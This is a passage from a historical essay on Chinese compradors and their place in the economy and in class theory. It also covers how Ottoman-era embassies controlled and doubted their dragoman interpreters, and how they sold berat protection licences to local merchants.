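Kailan found out about Liu by sending someone who could speak to the dealers. The Japanese trading company Mitsui built its whole business in China on the same idea, training its own staff in Chinese. It had stopped using compradors by 1899 and later won a large share of the textile market, especially in Manchuria.

Foreign firms now had more to gain from selling inland. The Treaty of Shimonoseki, which ended the Sino-Japanese War in 1895, let foreigners build factories in China, and railways were opening up the interior. Manufacturers wanted their cigarettes, oil and sugar in shops far from the ports. Cox and Chan cite Hao's judgement that compradors had by then become more of a barrier than a bridge, because they kept foreign firms inside the treaty ports.

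British-American Tobacco, founded in 1902, sent out Western salesmen with Chinese interpreters to find dealers, but it kept some of the comprador's methods. A dealer needed suitable premises, enough capital and two other merchants to guarantee him, and he signed an agreement covering the value of any cigarettes he took on credit. The company thus had guarantees from many small merchants instead of relying on one comprador for every guarantee.

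British-American Tobacco still found that the biggest Chinese merchants could sell more cheaply through their own networks than it could. It first tried to use them through a company it owned jointly with its former interpreter, Wu Ting Seng, but that company ran into financial trouble because Wu's connections were too weak. A second joint company, with the Cantonese merchant Cheang Park Chew, was selling more than a third of British-American Tobacco's cigarettes in China by 1923. British-American Tobacco owned 51 per cent of this company and controlled its accounts, but Cheang still became extremely rich.

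Swire moved more slowly. In 1906, under pressure from Japanese competitors, it appointed two sugar agents in Manchuria, who worked on commission and could sell no other firm's sugar. By 1924 it had 199 main agencies and 109 sub-agencies across China. Each agent had to provide a cash deposit or a guarantor. Agents tended to use the firm's money in their own ventures, so up to 14 foreign inspectors and 13 interpreters travelled around checking the unsold stock and the money owing. They aimed to visit each agency three times a year.

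| | 1908 | 1910 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar taken by Swire's inland agents, in piculs | 26,507 | 64,767 | Over 1 million |

Cox and colleagues believe the agencies helped the refinery survive the 1920s, when Jardine, Matheson's rival sugar company went into liquidation. Two firms are too few to show how much of the difference was due to the agencies. Swire had also left Guangdong and Guangxi, the two southern provinces nearest Hong Kong, to the Moks, and its compradors still guaranteed the agents elsewhere.

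The guarantees help explain why Swire kept its compradors for so long. As late as 1928, some in the company felt that Western-educated Chinese had "yet to prove themselves substantial men of business". American insurers in China were finding that a young graduate might sell insurance better than an old comprador, but he had no fortune to cover a customer's default. Keeping the compradors was also cheaper than building a national sales organisation all at once, and it gave them less reason to resist.

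After the claim over the sugar bags, Butterfield & Swire took most of its business away from the Hong Kong comprador's office and closed the office when Mok Kan Sang resigned in 1931. The firm made his brother, the author of the memoir, a Chinese manager in the sugar department. Several other former compradors took similar posts from 1932, with contracts much like their old ones. But the firm now employed the Chinese staff directly, and when a customer did not pay, the manager only had to "mediate whole-heartedly". Swire gained more control over its Chinese business, but it could no longer make a comprador pay for bad debts.

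## Compradors as industrialists, and the dispute over a comprador class

Other compradors had put their earnings into steamships, mines and mills long before Swire closed its comprador's office in Hong Kong. Foreign merchants at Shanghai seem not to have expected this. In 1870 their chamber of commerce reported that "the spirit of enterprise is all on the side of the foreigners" (quoted in Gentz, *Bridging in Shanghai's Commercial Revolution*, 2020). Three years later, Jardine, Matheson's former comprador took charge of a Chinese steamship company, which in 1877 bought out the fleet that Russell & Co. managed.

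### From foreign firms to Chinese companies

The former comprador was Tang Tingshu, whom foreigners called Tong King-sing. He had studied at a missionary school and interpreted for the Hong Kong government and the Chinese customs service. Jardine hired him in 1861 as a travelling salesman on the Yangzi. In 1862 he published *The Chinese Instructor*, a six-volume set of dialogues. He became Jardine's Shanghai comprador in 1863 and was later in charge of its compradors in the other ports.

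Two other men from his home county, Xiangshan, followed a similar path. Xu Run was comprador to Dent & Co., a British house that failed in 1867, and then traded in tea and property for himself. Zheng Guanying also started at Dent, and from 1874 he ran the Chinese side of Butterfield & Swire's shipping business.

Li Hongzhang, the most powerful provincial official in north China, founded the China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company in the winter of 1872–73 to win back coastal and river traffic from foreign steamers. His first manager came from the junk trade and raised little money. Li replaced him with Tang, who knew steamships and had rich friends, and Xu became Tang's deputy. Zheng left Swire to join them in 1882.

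The company operated under "official supervision, merchant management" (*guandu shangban*). Merchants bought the shares, ran the business and took the profits and losses. Li lent it public money and gave it the contract to carry tax grain to the north, which foreign lines could not bid for. In return, he had a say in who managed the company. According to Gentz, such merchant-managers had "some measure of official status" because they had bought official titles. Tang now relied on a Chinese official, whereas compradors relied on foreign employers to protect them from such officials.

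The company's steamers needed coal, and in the late 1870s Tang opened a modern mine for Li at Kaiping, in the same northern province. He also promoted a tramway there. Hao calculated how much of the capital in each modern industry came from compradors.

| Field of investment | Compradors' share of the capital (%) |
|---|---|
| British and American steamship companies, 1862–75 | 19.5 |
| Chinese-owned steamship companies, 1871–93 | 54.5 |
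| Chinese coal mines | 62.7 |
| Chinese machine manufacturing | 27.7 |
| Chinese cotton mills | 23.2 |

Compradors held even larger shares of the capital in the companies under official supervision: 77.8 per cent at China Merchants', 70.4 per cent at the Shanghai Cotton Cloth Mill, and all of it at Kaiping. Their share of the cotton industry as a whole was only 23 per cent, but the industry was much bigger, with capital of about 18 million dollars, so their holdings came to about 4.2 million. In shipping, they had about 500,000 taels in the British and American companies and more than twice as much in the Chinese ones.

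Hao's percentages depend on whom he counted as a comprador, and men like Xu had left their foreign employers years before they invested. The percentages are also a poor guide to control. The government held only 7 per cent of the capital in the Chinese steamship companies, but it had also lent heavily to China Merchants', and Li could remove the managers.

Gentz agrees with Hao that compradors learned modern business through "bridging", or daily work with Westerners. The clearest example is the joint-stock company with limited liability, which let Tang raise money far beyond his own family. Gentz also considers that Chinese merchants may have copied Western methods by watching, without absorbing the culture behind them, or that foreign competition may have forced them to adapt their own methods. China Merchants' doesn't show which explanation is right, because it had a manager trained at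 Jardine, a Western form of company and strong foreign rivals. After buying the Russell fleet, it also agreed with the British lines to fix freight rates, which suggests its managers were as willing to share the market with foreign shipping as to compete with it.

### The crisis of 1883

Compradors paid for some of these ventures with borrowed money. In 1883, as war with France approached, a large silk speculation collapsed at Shanghai. Foreign banks cut back the short-term chop loans that native banks depended on, and many native banks closed. Land and share prices fell together.

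The crisis ruined Xu. He had borrowed heavily from native banks to buy land and houses in the foreign settlements, and could not sell them for enough to repay the loans. He had also used China Merchants' money for his own purposes, and the company dismissed him in 1884. Tang left the same year and worked at Kaiping until his death in 1892. Li put the company under Sheng Xuanhuai, an official who had helped supervise it. Xu's conduct gave Li good reason to dismiss him, but the merchants who had put up most of the capital now had less say in how the company spent it.

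Zheng had also been managing the Shanghai Cotton Cloth Mill, which lost much of its money in the crash and did not begin production until about 1890. He had stood surety for his successor as comprador at Butterfield & Swire. When this man failed to pay what he owed, the firm had Zheng detained in Hong Kong in 1885, three years after he had left foreign employment.

### Zheng's commercial warfare

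Zheng set out his case for "commercial warfare" most fully in *Warnings to a Prosperous Age*, a collection of essays he published in the 1890s. He argued that foreign trade was doing China more harm than foreign armies, because people noticed and resisted an invasion but willingly bought foreign cloth and opium, gradually draining the country of silver. Since warships could not stop this loss, he thought China had to make the goods it was importing and sell more of its own abroad.

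This required machinery, technical schools and merchants with capital, and Zheng thought the government was discouraging all of them. He wanted to abolish the internal taxes that foreign goods could avoid with a transit pass, and to raise import duties. Treaties fixed those duties, so he wanted China to recover the right to set them. He asked for a ministry of commerce that would consult merchants, and he came to regard official supervision as a burden on the companies it was meant to help.

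He said that he had first learned commercial warfare from foreigners and then waged it against them. Not all compradors shared his views, but his career counts against the view that working for foreigners made a man their political ally.

### What Mao meant by the comprador class

Later revolutionaries held this view. Jiang's *The Initial Foundation and Dissemination of the CCP's Concept of Jieji阶级 (Class)* describes how Chinese communists took much of their language of class from Western socialism through Japanese translations. The Communist International in Moscow also taught that imperialism allied itself with the most backward groups in the colonies. Monthly Review traces this doctrine through the documents of the International's congresses.

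Mao Zedong's *Analysis of the Classes in Chinese Society* (1926) identified friends and enemies in the coming revolution. The familiar version describes the landlord and comprador classes as "wholly appendages of the international bourgeoisie", dependent on imperialism for their survival and growth. It says the biggest landlords and compradors "always side with imperialism".

This wording comes from the party's later official edition, the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung* (1965), in which the Central Committee's editors dated their note August 1951. In a version that Mao published in February 1926, he wrote of a "big bourgeoisie" that was the vassal of international capital. He included bankers, merchants, industrialists, great landlords, bureaucrats and warlords, fewer than a million people out of 400 million. By 1926 the comprador class could therefore include men who had never been compradors.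 Mao named Robert Ho Tung, who had been Jardine's comprador in Hong Kong, but he also named Zhang Jian, a scholar who had founded a cotton mill, and a son of Sheng Xuanhuai.

Mao distinguished this class from the national bourgeoisie, the owners of smaller Chinese banks and factories and the merchants who dealt in Chinese goods. He put their number at about four million. They resented foreign capital and the warlords, so they sometimes supported the revolution, but they also feared their own workers. Mao expected some of them to join the revolution and the rest to go over to its enemies.

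He drew the line by ties to foreign capital and assumed that all big banks, industries and trading businesses had such ties. He therefore used size in place of evidence of dependence. He admitted that some cases were hard to place, such as shops that sold both foreign and Chinese goods.

### How later writers changed the term

The economist Paul Baran used the comprador class to help explain poverty. In an essay on backwardness in the early 1950s, he argued that the small middle classes of poor countries were too weak to establish capitalist institutions and had adopted the values of the old ruling class. His book *The Political Economy of Growth* (1957) examines who receives a country's economic surplus and what they do with it. Baran described merchants who prospered through their ties to foreign firms and joined with landowners and local monopolists to defend the existing order. Their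 failure to invest mattered more to him than whom they served. Zigedy's *Revisiting Paul Baran's 'The Political Economy of Growth' for today* (2025) quotes a passage in which he says that the fruits of exploitation went abroad or supported "a parasitic bourgeoisie at home".

Andre Gunder Frank went further in *Lumpenbourgeoisie: Lumpendevelopment* (1972). He was a leading writer of the dependency school, which held that trade with rich countries kept poor ones poor. Frank thought that Latin America's ruling classes as a whole had grown out of that trade and had chosen policies that deepened their countries' dependence. Mao still hoped to win over part of the national bourgeoisie, but Frank saw hardly any such class to win over.

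Revolutionaries who accept his conclusion have no reason to seek allies among local capitalists. *Dependency Theory and Latin American Historiography* connects Frank's work to a political project whose failure strengthened the conservative reaction across most of Latin America. The historian Robert Brenner, in *The origins of capitalist development*, objects that Frank's school explains underdevelopment by the market and neglects class structures, which arise from struggles within a society and then shape its economy for an epoch. On this view, a historian explaining why Xu put his money into Shanghai houses would need to know what he could have earned elsewhere in China and who could have taken it from him.

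Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist who joined the Algerian independence movement, applied a similar idea to newly independent African states in "The Pitfalls of National Consciousness". He expected the national middle class to take over the colonists' offices and businesses and act as an agent for Western companies, because it had little capital or industry of its own. Mao had distinguished compradors from the national bourgeoisie, but Fanon thought the national bourgeoisie would itself become an intermediary once in power.

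The political theorist Nicos Poulantzas gave the most precise definitions in *Classes in Contemporary Capitalism*, in the 1970s. His comprador bourgeoisie has no base of its own for accumulating capital. It is simply an intermediary for foreign capital, and is subordinate to it economically, politically and ideologically. A national bourgeoisie has conflicts with foreign capital serious enough to give it some political and ideological independence, and it can sometimes join a struggle against imperialism. Poulantzas warned against equating the national bourgeoisie with industry, small firms or the home market, since some industrialists are completely dependent on foreigners and some large exporters are not.

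He added a third group, the internal bourgeoisie, to describe European capitalists under American dominance. They had their own factories and capital but depended on American patents, orders and technical standards. Although they had real disputes with American firms, they could not pursue an independent policy. Bürbaumer has since used the concept in *Alliances et accumulation* to explain the United States' growing conflict with China and Russia.

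By these definitions, Tang at Jardine in 1863 had much in common with Poulantzas's compradors, though private trade gave many men in his position some capital of their own. Later, at China Merchants', he was nearer to the internal bourgeoisie. His company had its own ships and shareholders, but it fixed rates with the British lines and relied on a money market in which foreign banks could restrict credit. The term "internal bourgeoisie" fits Qing shipping companies better than either of the older terms, although Poulantzas devised it for other cases.

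### The argument in three steps

Writers who treat compradors as a political class usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A comprador's income depends on foreign capital.
2. His interests follow his income.
3. His political conduct follows his interests.

If all three premises hold, compradors will side with foreign capital in politics, and a revolutionary can identify his enemies from their account books.

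The first premise describes a new comprador fairly well, since his salary and commission came from a foreign firm. It fits men who owned tea businesses, native banks or most of a coal mine much less well. By the end of the century, the relationship had reversed in some places. Gentz cites the traveller Isabella Bird, who reported in 1899 that Chinese merchants had driven British firms out of the import trade at Hankow, a port on the Yangzi. These merchants had branches in Shanghai, where they hired brokers who spoke pidgin to buy from the foreign importers.

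However, the 1883 crisis shows that a merchant could depend on foreign capital without having a foreign employer. Xu had left Dent long before, but he borrowed from banks that borrowed from foreigners. A defender of the first premise can fairly say that Hao's figures cover share ownership but not the source of credit.

Even where the first premise is true, the second does not easily follow. A man can depend on a firm and still gain at its expense, as the Moks did with Swire's sugar. He can also have several sources of income that give him conflicting interests. A merchant with shares in both China Merchants' and a British steamship line would have wanted the two to fix rates rather than compete, because he gained from high freight charges whoever owned the ships. His interests conflicted with those of the Chinese merchants who paid those charges.

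Zheng's essays of the 1890s are consistent with the third premise, because by then he was managing Chinese companies, which stood to gain from a higher tariff and lower internal taxes. *Easy Words*, which he published in 1880 while still working for Butterfield & Swire, is better evidence against it. It already called for China to control its own tariff, which his employers presumably did not want. But Zheng was only one man, and unusually outspoken. The merchants who supported or broke the boycotts and strikes of 1905–27 offer a broader test.

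### Did western Anatolia have a comprador class?

The sociologist Reşat Kasaba asked the same question about the Ottoman Empire in a 1988 article, "Was There a Comprador Bourgeoisie in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Western Anatolia?" The region exported figs, raisins, cotton and other goods to Europe through the port of Izmir, and most of the merchants who linked growers to exporters were Greeks or Armenians. Western Anatolia is therefore where one would most expect to find a comprador class, if the empire had one.

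Kasaba's answer was largely no, which rejects the first of the three premises. These merchants lent money to growers, collected taxes under contract and controlled the inland trade, so their wealth did not simply come from serving foreigners. European merchants tried to reach the growers without them, with little success. The local merchants benefited from growing trade with Europe but competed with European merchants for the profits.

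Frangakis-Syrett's *Western and Local Entrepreneurs in Izmir* (1993) also finds that local capital and business activity grew during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as Western firms became more involved in the region's economy. This makes it hard to argue that foreign capital kept local capital from growing. But both could have grown through the same export trade, so the finding does not show that local merchants would have done well without European buyers.

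Other scholars keep the older view. İlgen, in *The Union Twings of Western Anatolia with World-Economy and Minorities Role (1876-1908)*, calls the Greek and Armenian middlemen collaborationists. Keyder, in *The Political Economy of Turkish Democracy*, describes a "comprador merchant bourgeoisie", largely Greek and Armenian, that "would naturally support" legal and political reform to create a market society. With "naturally", he infers the merchants' politics directly from how they earned their income. Even if he is right about their politics, supporting reform would not show that they were compradors, because courts that enforced contracts would have been as useful to a local merchant competing with Europeans as to one working for them.

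Göçek's *Rise of the Bourgeoisie* explains these merchants' political weakness differently. It argues that war, Western trade and Western ideas produced an Ottoman bourgeoisie split into commercial and bureaucratic parts, and that this split helped bring about the empire's decline. On this account, a merchant could have plenty of his own capital but no allies in the government, unlike Xu and Tang, whom Li Hongzhang supported for as long as it suited him. Such a merchant's political weakness would not show whether he depended on foreigners.

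### A place in the economy or a kind of behaviour

Defenders of the term can reply that patriotic compradors do not count against it, because it describes a position in the economy, not each person's conduct. Poulantzas distinguished a class's place in the structure from the side it takes in a particular conflict. Zheng could therefore hate the treaties and still spend his years at Swire helping a British line take cargo from Chinese ships, a job someone else would have done if he had resigned.

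The history of the Kaiping mines supports them. Compradors had supplied all the capital, but a British company gained control during the Boxer rising of 1900, and the mines later became part of Kailan, Liu Hongsheng's employer. Tang's intentions were not enough to keep the mines in Chinese hands. But his successors and the Qing government might have kept them, and the mines were lost during a war, which is an unusual test of what a class can achieve.

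The reply also limits how the term can be used. Mao wanted to know whom to fight, so he needed people's place in the economy to predict their conduct. Someone who says that the term predicts nothing about conduct can no longer use it to call a merchant an enemy, or to explain a merchant's politics, as Keyder does. Robinson's theory explains that conduct instead by the bargain each man had to keep with his own society.

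Historians can test both readings on the same merchants. If the term describes a position, replacing one comprador with another of different opinions should have had little effect on where the firm's profits went, and companies that compradors founded should have stayed dependent on foreign credit whatever their managers wanted. A historian could compare companies that had more foreign credit before 1883 with those that had less, and see which survived. If the term predicts conduct, the evidence has to come from occasions when siding with foreigners hurt a merchant, such as a boycott or a tariff dispute. Merchants who earned most of their income from foreign firms should then have behaved differently from otherwise similar merchants who did not, and those who moved their money into Chinese companies should have changed their politics afterwards.

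Such a test would work only if historians decided who was a comprador before they looked at his politics. The argument over who counts as a comprador also continued after the treaty ports ended. Many sociologists believe that competing in world markets has detached capitalists in poorer countries from their nations. *Conquering, Comprador, or Competitive* (2005) disputes this claim.

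## Dragomans and the control of translation

Ambassadors at Constantinople found it harder to check their dragomans than foreign firms did to check their compradors. Swire could compare what it had paid for sugar bags with the market price, but an ambassador who knew no Turkish had little to compare his dragoman's words with. A dragoman who got a message wrong could also damage relations between two states.

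### Two kinds of dragoman

The Porte and the foreign embassies each employed their own dragomans. In the sixteenth century, the Porte relied on converts to Islam. One of them, the Hungarian-born Murad Bey, translated Cicero's essay on old age into Turkish, according to Daily Sabah (2014). From the later seventeenth century until 1821, the Phanariots, Greek Orthodox families named after Istanbul's Phanar (Fener) district, held the post of Grand Dragoman. The Grand Dragoman worked beside the *reis efendi*, the official in charge of foreign affairs, and received the news the embassies' dragomans brought. Alexander Mavrocordato, who took office in 1673, knew at least seven languages. According to The Irish Times' *The last of the dragomans*, he received the title "minister of the secrets", and his associates also called him "Judas", among other names.

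Embassy dragomans often came from the Latin (Roman Catholic) families of Pera, the hilltop suburb where the embassies stood. These families traced their roots to Italian settlers who had arrived before the Ottoman conquest. Cernovodeanu notes that interpreters dealing with the Porte had to know Islamic law as well as Turkish, Latin, Greek and other languages. An embassy dragoman held a berat, an Ottoman licence that gave him some of a foreigner's tax and legal privileges. Ambassadors also sold berats to merchants who did no interpreting.

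The Levant Company, the body of English merchants that financed the British embassy until the early nineteenth century, originally allowed the embassy three dragomans and three apprentices, but ambassadors nearly always wanted more. The first dragoman handled the most sensitive business and could usually read anything in the embassy's archives (Berridge 2003, *English Dragomans and Oriental Secretaries*).

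The Porte's dragomans and the embassies' dragomans knew one another well, and some were related. Mavrocordato's predecessor, Panagiotis Nikousios, had worked for the Habsburg embassy. He stayed friends with Venetian dragomans for decades and told them what was going on in the grand vizier's chambers. Rothman's *The Dragoman Renaissance* (2021) finds that two of Mavrocordato's sons married relatives of one of these Venetian dragomans. Venice's resident representative, the bailo, sent one of the brides four robes.

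### A warning in June 1806

Sonyel, in *The Protégé System in the Ottoman Empire and Its Abuses*, describes a negotiation in which a dragoman carried a threat of war. The Porte was withdrawing privileges that Ottoman subjects had obtained from Russia, and gave Greek shipowners eight days to surrender their Russian papers or lose their property. The British ambassador, Charles Arbuthnot, feared war between the two empires. He sent his dragoman, Pisani, to ask whether the Porte had decided on war. If it had not, Pisani was to urge the *reis efendi* to consider how Russia would react, and to tell him that war with Russia would also mean war with Britain.

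A dragoman was often the ambassador's adviser as well as his interpreter, so he could influence a message before he was given it to translate. An ambassador who wanted to know what was customary at the Porte, or how a minister would take a threat, was likely to ask the dragoman who would deliver it. He could look for precedents in the archives, but his first dragoman probably knew them better. That spring Pisani had also drawn up a report for Arbuthnot on how many berats each embassy held.

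Pisani then had to put the message into Turkish. Arbuthnot meant that war with Britain was inevitable if the Porte fought Russia. A cautious interpreter could have made war sound only likely, or asked the question and postponed the threat. Arbuthnot could have demanded a written text, but he would have needed someone else to read it to him. Berridge finds that no ambassador appears to have spoken Turkish after the embassy's early years.

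Arbuthnot was not there when Pisani spoke, which was normal, since dragomans spent much more time translating documents and visiting officials alone than interpreting conversations between others. If the *reis efendi* had asked whether Britain would fight even if Russia attacked first, Pisani would have had to answer or politely avoid the question, and the Ottomans could reasonably have taken his answer as Britain's.

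When Pisani reported back, he could have left out an insult, or a concession he had made without permission, and Arbuthnot would have had to judge the report mainly by what the Porte did next. The sultan's Grand Council met and decided to appease the Russian minister, as Arbuthnot wanted, so Pisani must have said something alarming. But Arbuthnot could not know from this whether Pisani had used the words he was given, or whether milder ones would have worked. Sonyel's account relies on Arbuthnot's dispatch to London, which presumably relied on Pisani. The settlement did not last, and the Ottomans and Russia were at war by the end of the year.

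Ambassadors had some ways to check on their dragomans. Berridge lists embassy doctors, the occasional secretary who knew Turkish, and the Porte's own Grand Dragoman, with whom an ambassador might share a language. Robert Liston, the British ambassador in 1794–95, could speak to the Grand Dragoman in Greek or Hebrew. Ambassadors used these channels for particularly sensitive matters, so a dragoman probably had the most freedom in routine business.

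### Two translations of a sultan's letter

Written translations are easier to check than spoken ones because the original may survive. In 1594 North African corsairs raided a Venetian galley in Ottoman waters in the Adriatic. Venice protested, and Sultan Murad III replied to the doge, the head of the Venetian state. Girolamo Alberti translated the letter in Constantinople, and about a month later Giacomo de Nores translated it in Venice, apparently without knowing about Alberti's version. Rothman compares the two translations in *Interpreting Dragomans*.

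| Subject | Alberti | De Nores |
|---|---|---|
| The sultan's grant of privileges to Venice | "sworn Imperial Articles" | A covenant of peace and an agreement between the two parties |
| The corsairs' ships | Turkish galleys | Muslim galleys |
| The peace | Between "us" | Between "the two parties" |
| Whom Venice must not help | "our enemies" | "their enemies" |

The first difference affects the legal meaning. The original refers to an imperial letter of oath, which the sultan granted on his own authority. Alberti's phrase keeps this sense, but De Nores turned it into an agreement between two sides. A Venetian official who read only De Nores's version might have thought the sultan accepted being bound as an equal party. Readings of a treaty could have large consequences, as when Russia used the 1774 treaty of Küçük Kaynarca to justify intervening on behalf of Ottoman Christians.

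De Nores translated the sultan's description of the ships more accurately than Alberti did. The sultan had called them Muslim, which allowed for the fact that the corsairs were not necessarily Turks and that the Porte had only limited control over them. Alberti used the usual Venetian word, which could mean either Muslim or Turkish, and so lost the distinction.

Rothman connects these choices to the two men's lives. Alberti came from a family of Venetian state secretaries and had spent twelve years in the bailo's house, where he learned the standard phrases. De Nores was an infant when the Ottomans conquered Cyprus and took him captive. He grew up as an Ottoman gunner's slave before a merchant bought his freedom for 260 ducats, and he probably learned most of his Italian while working as an interpreter in Venice. A few months after translating the letter, he petitioned for promotion, stressing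 the blood his family had shed for Venice. He had good reason to write "their enemies" rather than "our enemies", even in a sultan's letter.

Rothman cautions that the comparison cannot be conclusive, and she does not claim that it changed what Venice did. Neither man seems to have meant to deceive, but they gave different accounts of what the sultan had promised. Venice could have discovered the discrepancy by comparing the translations, whereas Arbuthnot had no second version of what Pisani said.

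### Were the dragomans disloyal?

Employers complained about dragomans' timidity at least as much as their treachery. In 1576 the bailo Antonio Tiepolo wrote that his dragoman weakened his arguments and showed fear because the man was an Ottoman subject. A century later Paul Rycaut, secretary at the English embassy, blamed interpreters' "mincing and submission" on the same cause. Dragomans had reason to be afraid, since the Ottomans hanged one Venetian grand dragoman, Marcantonio Borisi, and strangled another, Giovanni Antonio Grillo, in 1649.

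Some dragomans could be bold. In 1573 an Ottoman governor demanded a thousand gold coins from Mateca Salvago, who had brought him the usual present of silk and other cloth. Salvago replied that money was not customary. When the governor said that cloth was not customary either, Salvago told him that he "could not say what was not true". The bailo, who reported this exchange, was not in the room. He presumably heard about it from Salvago, who had good reason to make himself sound brave.

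Some ambassadors valued the caution that others complained about. Berridge notes that the more experienced ones knew their dragomans helped them by softening the language of short-tempered envoys. Liston thought an Englishman might feel obliged to stand on his national character at the wrong moment, and that a local interpreter's "pliability and mild deportment" might then secure an important point.

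The Levant Company was less forgiving of the dragomans. In 1814, when Liston asked for higher pay for them, it wrote of its "mortification at their continual defeats" in commercial disputes at the Porte. In 1819 it told the foreign secretary that a dragoman might not dare to deliver a message "with all its original energy", and it also blamed Liston for being too mild. But the company had lost much of its influence. The government had paid the ambassador since 1804, and he could now leave commercial business to a consul-general, who had much less influence with the Ottomans. The company could not easily tell a badly delivered complaint from one that the Porte had understood and rejected. Blaming the dragomans also gave it a reason not to pay them more.

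Francis Chabert earned praise for rescuing embassy property from a fire in 1810, and became first dragoman in 1824. By 1826 people at the embassy strongly suspected him of passing its secrets to the Prussian envoy. Berridge reports the suspicion but does not settle whether it was true.

Family ties made leaks easy. The Navon, Piron and Parada families placed sons with the Venetians and with several rival embassies. The Venetians officially disapproved, but they got useful news through these relatives. In 1641 two baili advised against dismissing any dragoman or apprentice, however incompetent, because the French and English would hire him immediately. Giovanni Piron was still on the payroll as an apprentice at seventy-five. He came to the bailo's house only at Easter and Christmas, and the Venetian secretary was content for him to stay away because his brother worked for the English.

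A dragoman knew his employer's secrets, which raised the value of his best alternative in the earlier inequality and made dismissal a risky punishment. The Venetians preferred to recruit the sons, nephews and sons-in-law of their dragomans, so a dragoman was more likely to stay for his family's sake. Even so, the Venetian dragomans attempted a work stoppage in 1660.

Rothman thinks employers accused dragomans of disloyalty for their own purposes. The evidence for this is good where the complaint followed a failure, as with the Levant Company. The evidence is weaker against suspicions like those about Chabert, because a dragoman who sold secrets successfully would have left few traces. The records give much better evidence of caution and divided family interests than of regular betrayal, but they cannot show that betrayal was rare.

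### Schools for young interpreters

From the middle of the sixteenth century, Venice tried to train its own people as dragomans by sending boys and young men to live in the bailo's house as *giovani di lingua*, or "language youths". They studied Turkish and followed senior dragomans on their rounds for seven years or more. The bailo reported on their progress, although he usually knew no Turkish.

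Few of the Venetians became dragomans. Rothman counts 94 apprentices and dragomans between 1570 and 1720, of whom only 15 came from Venetian citizen families, 24 from Venice's colonies and at least 55 from Ottoman families. Between 1627 and 1629 Venice lost three Venetian-born apprentices when two converted to Islam and one was banished for a crime. Some who stayed married into the families of Pera, whose loyalty Venice had sent them to counterbalance. The long apprenticeship worked better on local boys, some of whom came to think of themselves as Venice's men.

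The French copied the Venetian school. Capuchin friars in Constantinople had been training the sons of local European families since 1629, and in 1669 the French government adopted their school. It planned to send six ten-year-olds from France every three years, at the expense of the Marseille chamber of commerce. From 1721 the boys studied in Paris first and travelled at 15 or 16, when they were presumably more firmly French. When Liston took the Constantinople school as a model in 1814, it had about twelve students and was already in decline, as the French were moving more of the training to Paris.

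The British were slower. An attempt to use British-born dragomans had failed in the 1640s, and a scheme to educate Greek boys at Oxford later in the century also disappointed its sponsors. In 1814 Liston proposed sending out boys of 10 to 12, possibly from charitable institutions, because children of good family would find better careers at home. The Levant Company had hoped for "young men of respectable connections", and nothing came of the plan. The government instead kept the first dragoman and appointed an "oriental secretary", a British-born official with some Turkish who could make the ambassador less dependent on the dragomans.

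An experiment with student interpreters in the 1840s failed. A small academy opened at Ortaköy, outside the city, in 1877 and did much better. By the end of the century, British-born dragomans had largely taken over. The embassy's last two chief dragomans, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Andrew Ryan, were both Catholics from the south of Ireland. In 1913 a former honorary attaché wrote that Fitzmaurice "loathes ... England".

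### The Porte replaces the Phanariots

The Porte also depended on interpreters whose work it could not easily check. When Greeks rebelled against Ottoman rule in the spring of 1821, the Porte executed the Grand Dragoman, Constantine Mourouzis. It also hanged the Orthodox patriarch, who had excommunicated the rebels, so Mourouzis's execution is poor evidence of his guilt. The Porte no longer trusted the Phanariots, but it had very few Muslim officials who could read French.

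The Porte tried one more Greek translator and then turned to Yahya Naci Efendi, a convert to Islam who taught at the engineering school. He translated documents and trained others in the new Translation Office, which remained small until the Porte enlarged it in 1833, after a war with its governor of Egypt had made European diplomacy more urgent. Two of the men who worked there in the 1830s, Âli and Fuad, later became foreign ministers and grand viziers. An ambassador could speak to either of them in French and compare the answer with his dragoman's report. He still needed a dragoman to deal with most other officials and to read anything in Turkish.

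## How foreign protection was sold to Ottoman subjects

During the eighteenth century, foreign embassies regularly sold local merchants berats, the licences meant for embassy dragomans (interpreters). The buyers were mostly Greeks, Armenians and Jews, who paid many times a labourer's yearly earnings for lower taxes and access to a foreign court.

### From interpreter's licence to commodity

The capitulations allowed ambassadors and consuls to appoint non-Muslim Ottoman subjects as dragomans, but the dragomans' protection came from the sultan. Zwierlein points out in *Between protection by international law and credit networks* that even a new ambassador needed a berat from the sultan before he could take up his duties. The Porte then granted the ambassador a limited number of berats for dragomans, and he chose who received them.

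*The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* (Kuran 2004) reports that a typical consul had only two or three dragomans until the eighteenth century. As more merchants asked for protection, many consuls took on far more dragomans, most of them "honorary dragomans" who were interpreters in name only. In 1793 the governor of Aleppo reported that 1,500 consular dragomans were trading in the city and paying no taxes. He had reason to exaggerate, but a commission from Istanbul found only six real interpreters among them, according to *Osmanlı Devletinde Protégé (Koruma) Sistemi* (Konan 2009).

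Ambassadors came to rely on the income. In 1786 the Dutch ambassador, van Dedem, complained that he had not sold a berat for some time and urged his consul in Aleppo to try harder. The consul replied that the Porte's strictness was putting merchants off, and hinted that a lower price might help. Embassies also exchanged some berats for political influence or secret information.

### Buying, keeping and losing a berat

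A merchant who wanted a berat could ask a consul to recommend him to the ambassador. The ambassador obtained the document from the Porte and collected the payment. The berat stated the holder's name and place of residence, and his protection began only on the date of issue. Officials sometimes added notes to the berat, most often to link it to other records, reappoint the holder or cancel it.

A berat holder kept his privileges as long as he kept his nominal post. Konan, following the historian Maurits van den Boogert, says a holder's heirs could not inherit or sell the berat. When the holder died, the consulate sent it back to the embassy in Istanbul, presumably so the ambassador could sell the post again.

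Historians differ on whether a berat also protected the holder's family. Konan says that an interpreter's relatives had no protection even while he was in post. Vanneste (2022), in *Intra-European Litigation in Eighteenth-Century Izmir*, says that a purchased berat covered the holder's sons and two "servants", and wives benefited from their husbands' legal protection. Vanneste is probably right about the eighteenth century, because Konan also describes the exclusion of families as one of the main innovations of an 1863 Ottoman regulation.

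From the second half of the eighteenth century, embassies also sold the servants' places separately, at a lower price but with the same privileges. An ambassador could therefore make three sales for each interpreter he was supposed to employ.

Vanneste takes prices for Dutch berats from the economic historian Cihan Artunç. In 1759 a berat cost 2,500 kuruş (Ottoman silver coins), almost 18 times what an unskilled worker in Istanbul earned in a year. By 1803 it cost 4,500 kuruş, about 32 times the yearly wage. Both figures imply a wage of about 140 kuruş a year, so they seem to be based on the same wage. If wages rose between the two dates, the 1803 berat was less expensive relative to wages than the second figure suggests.

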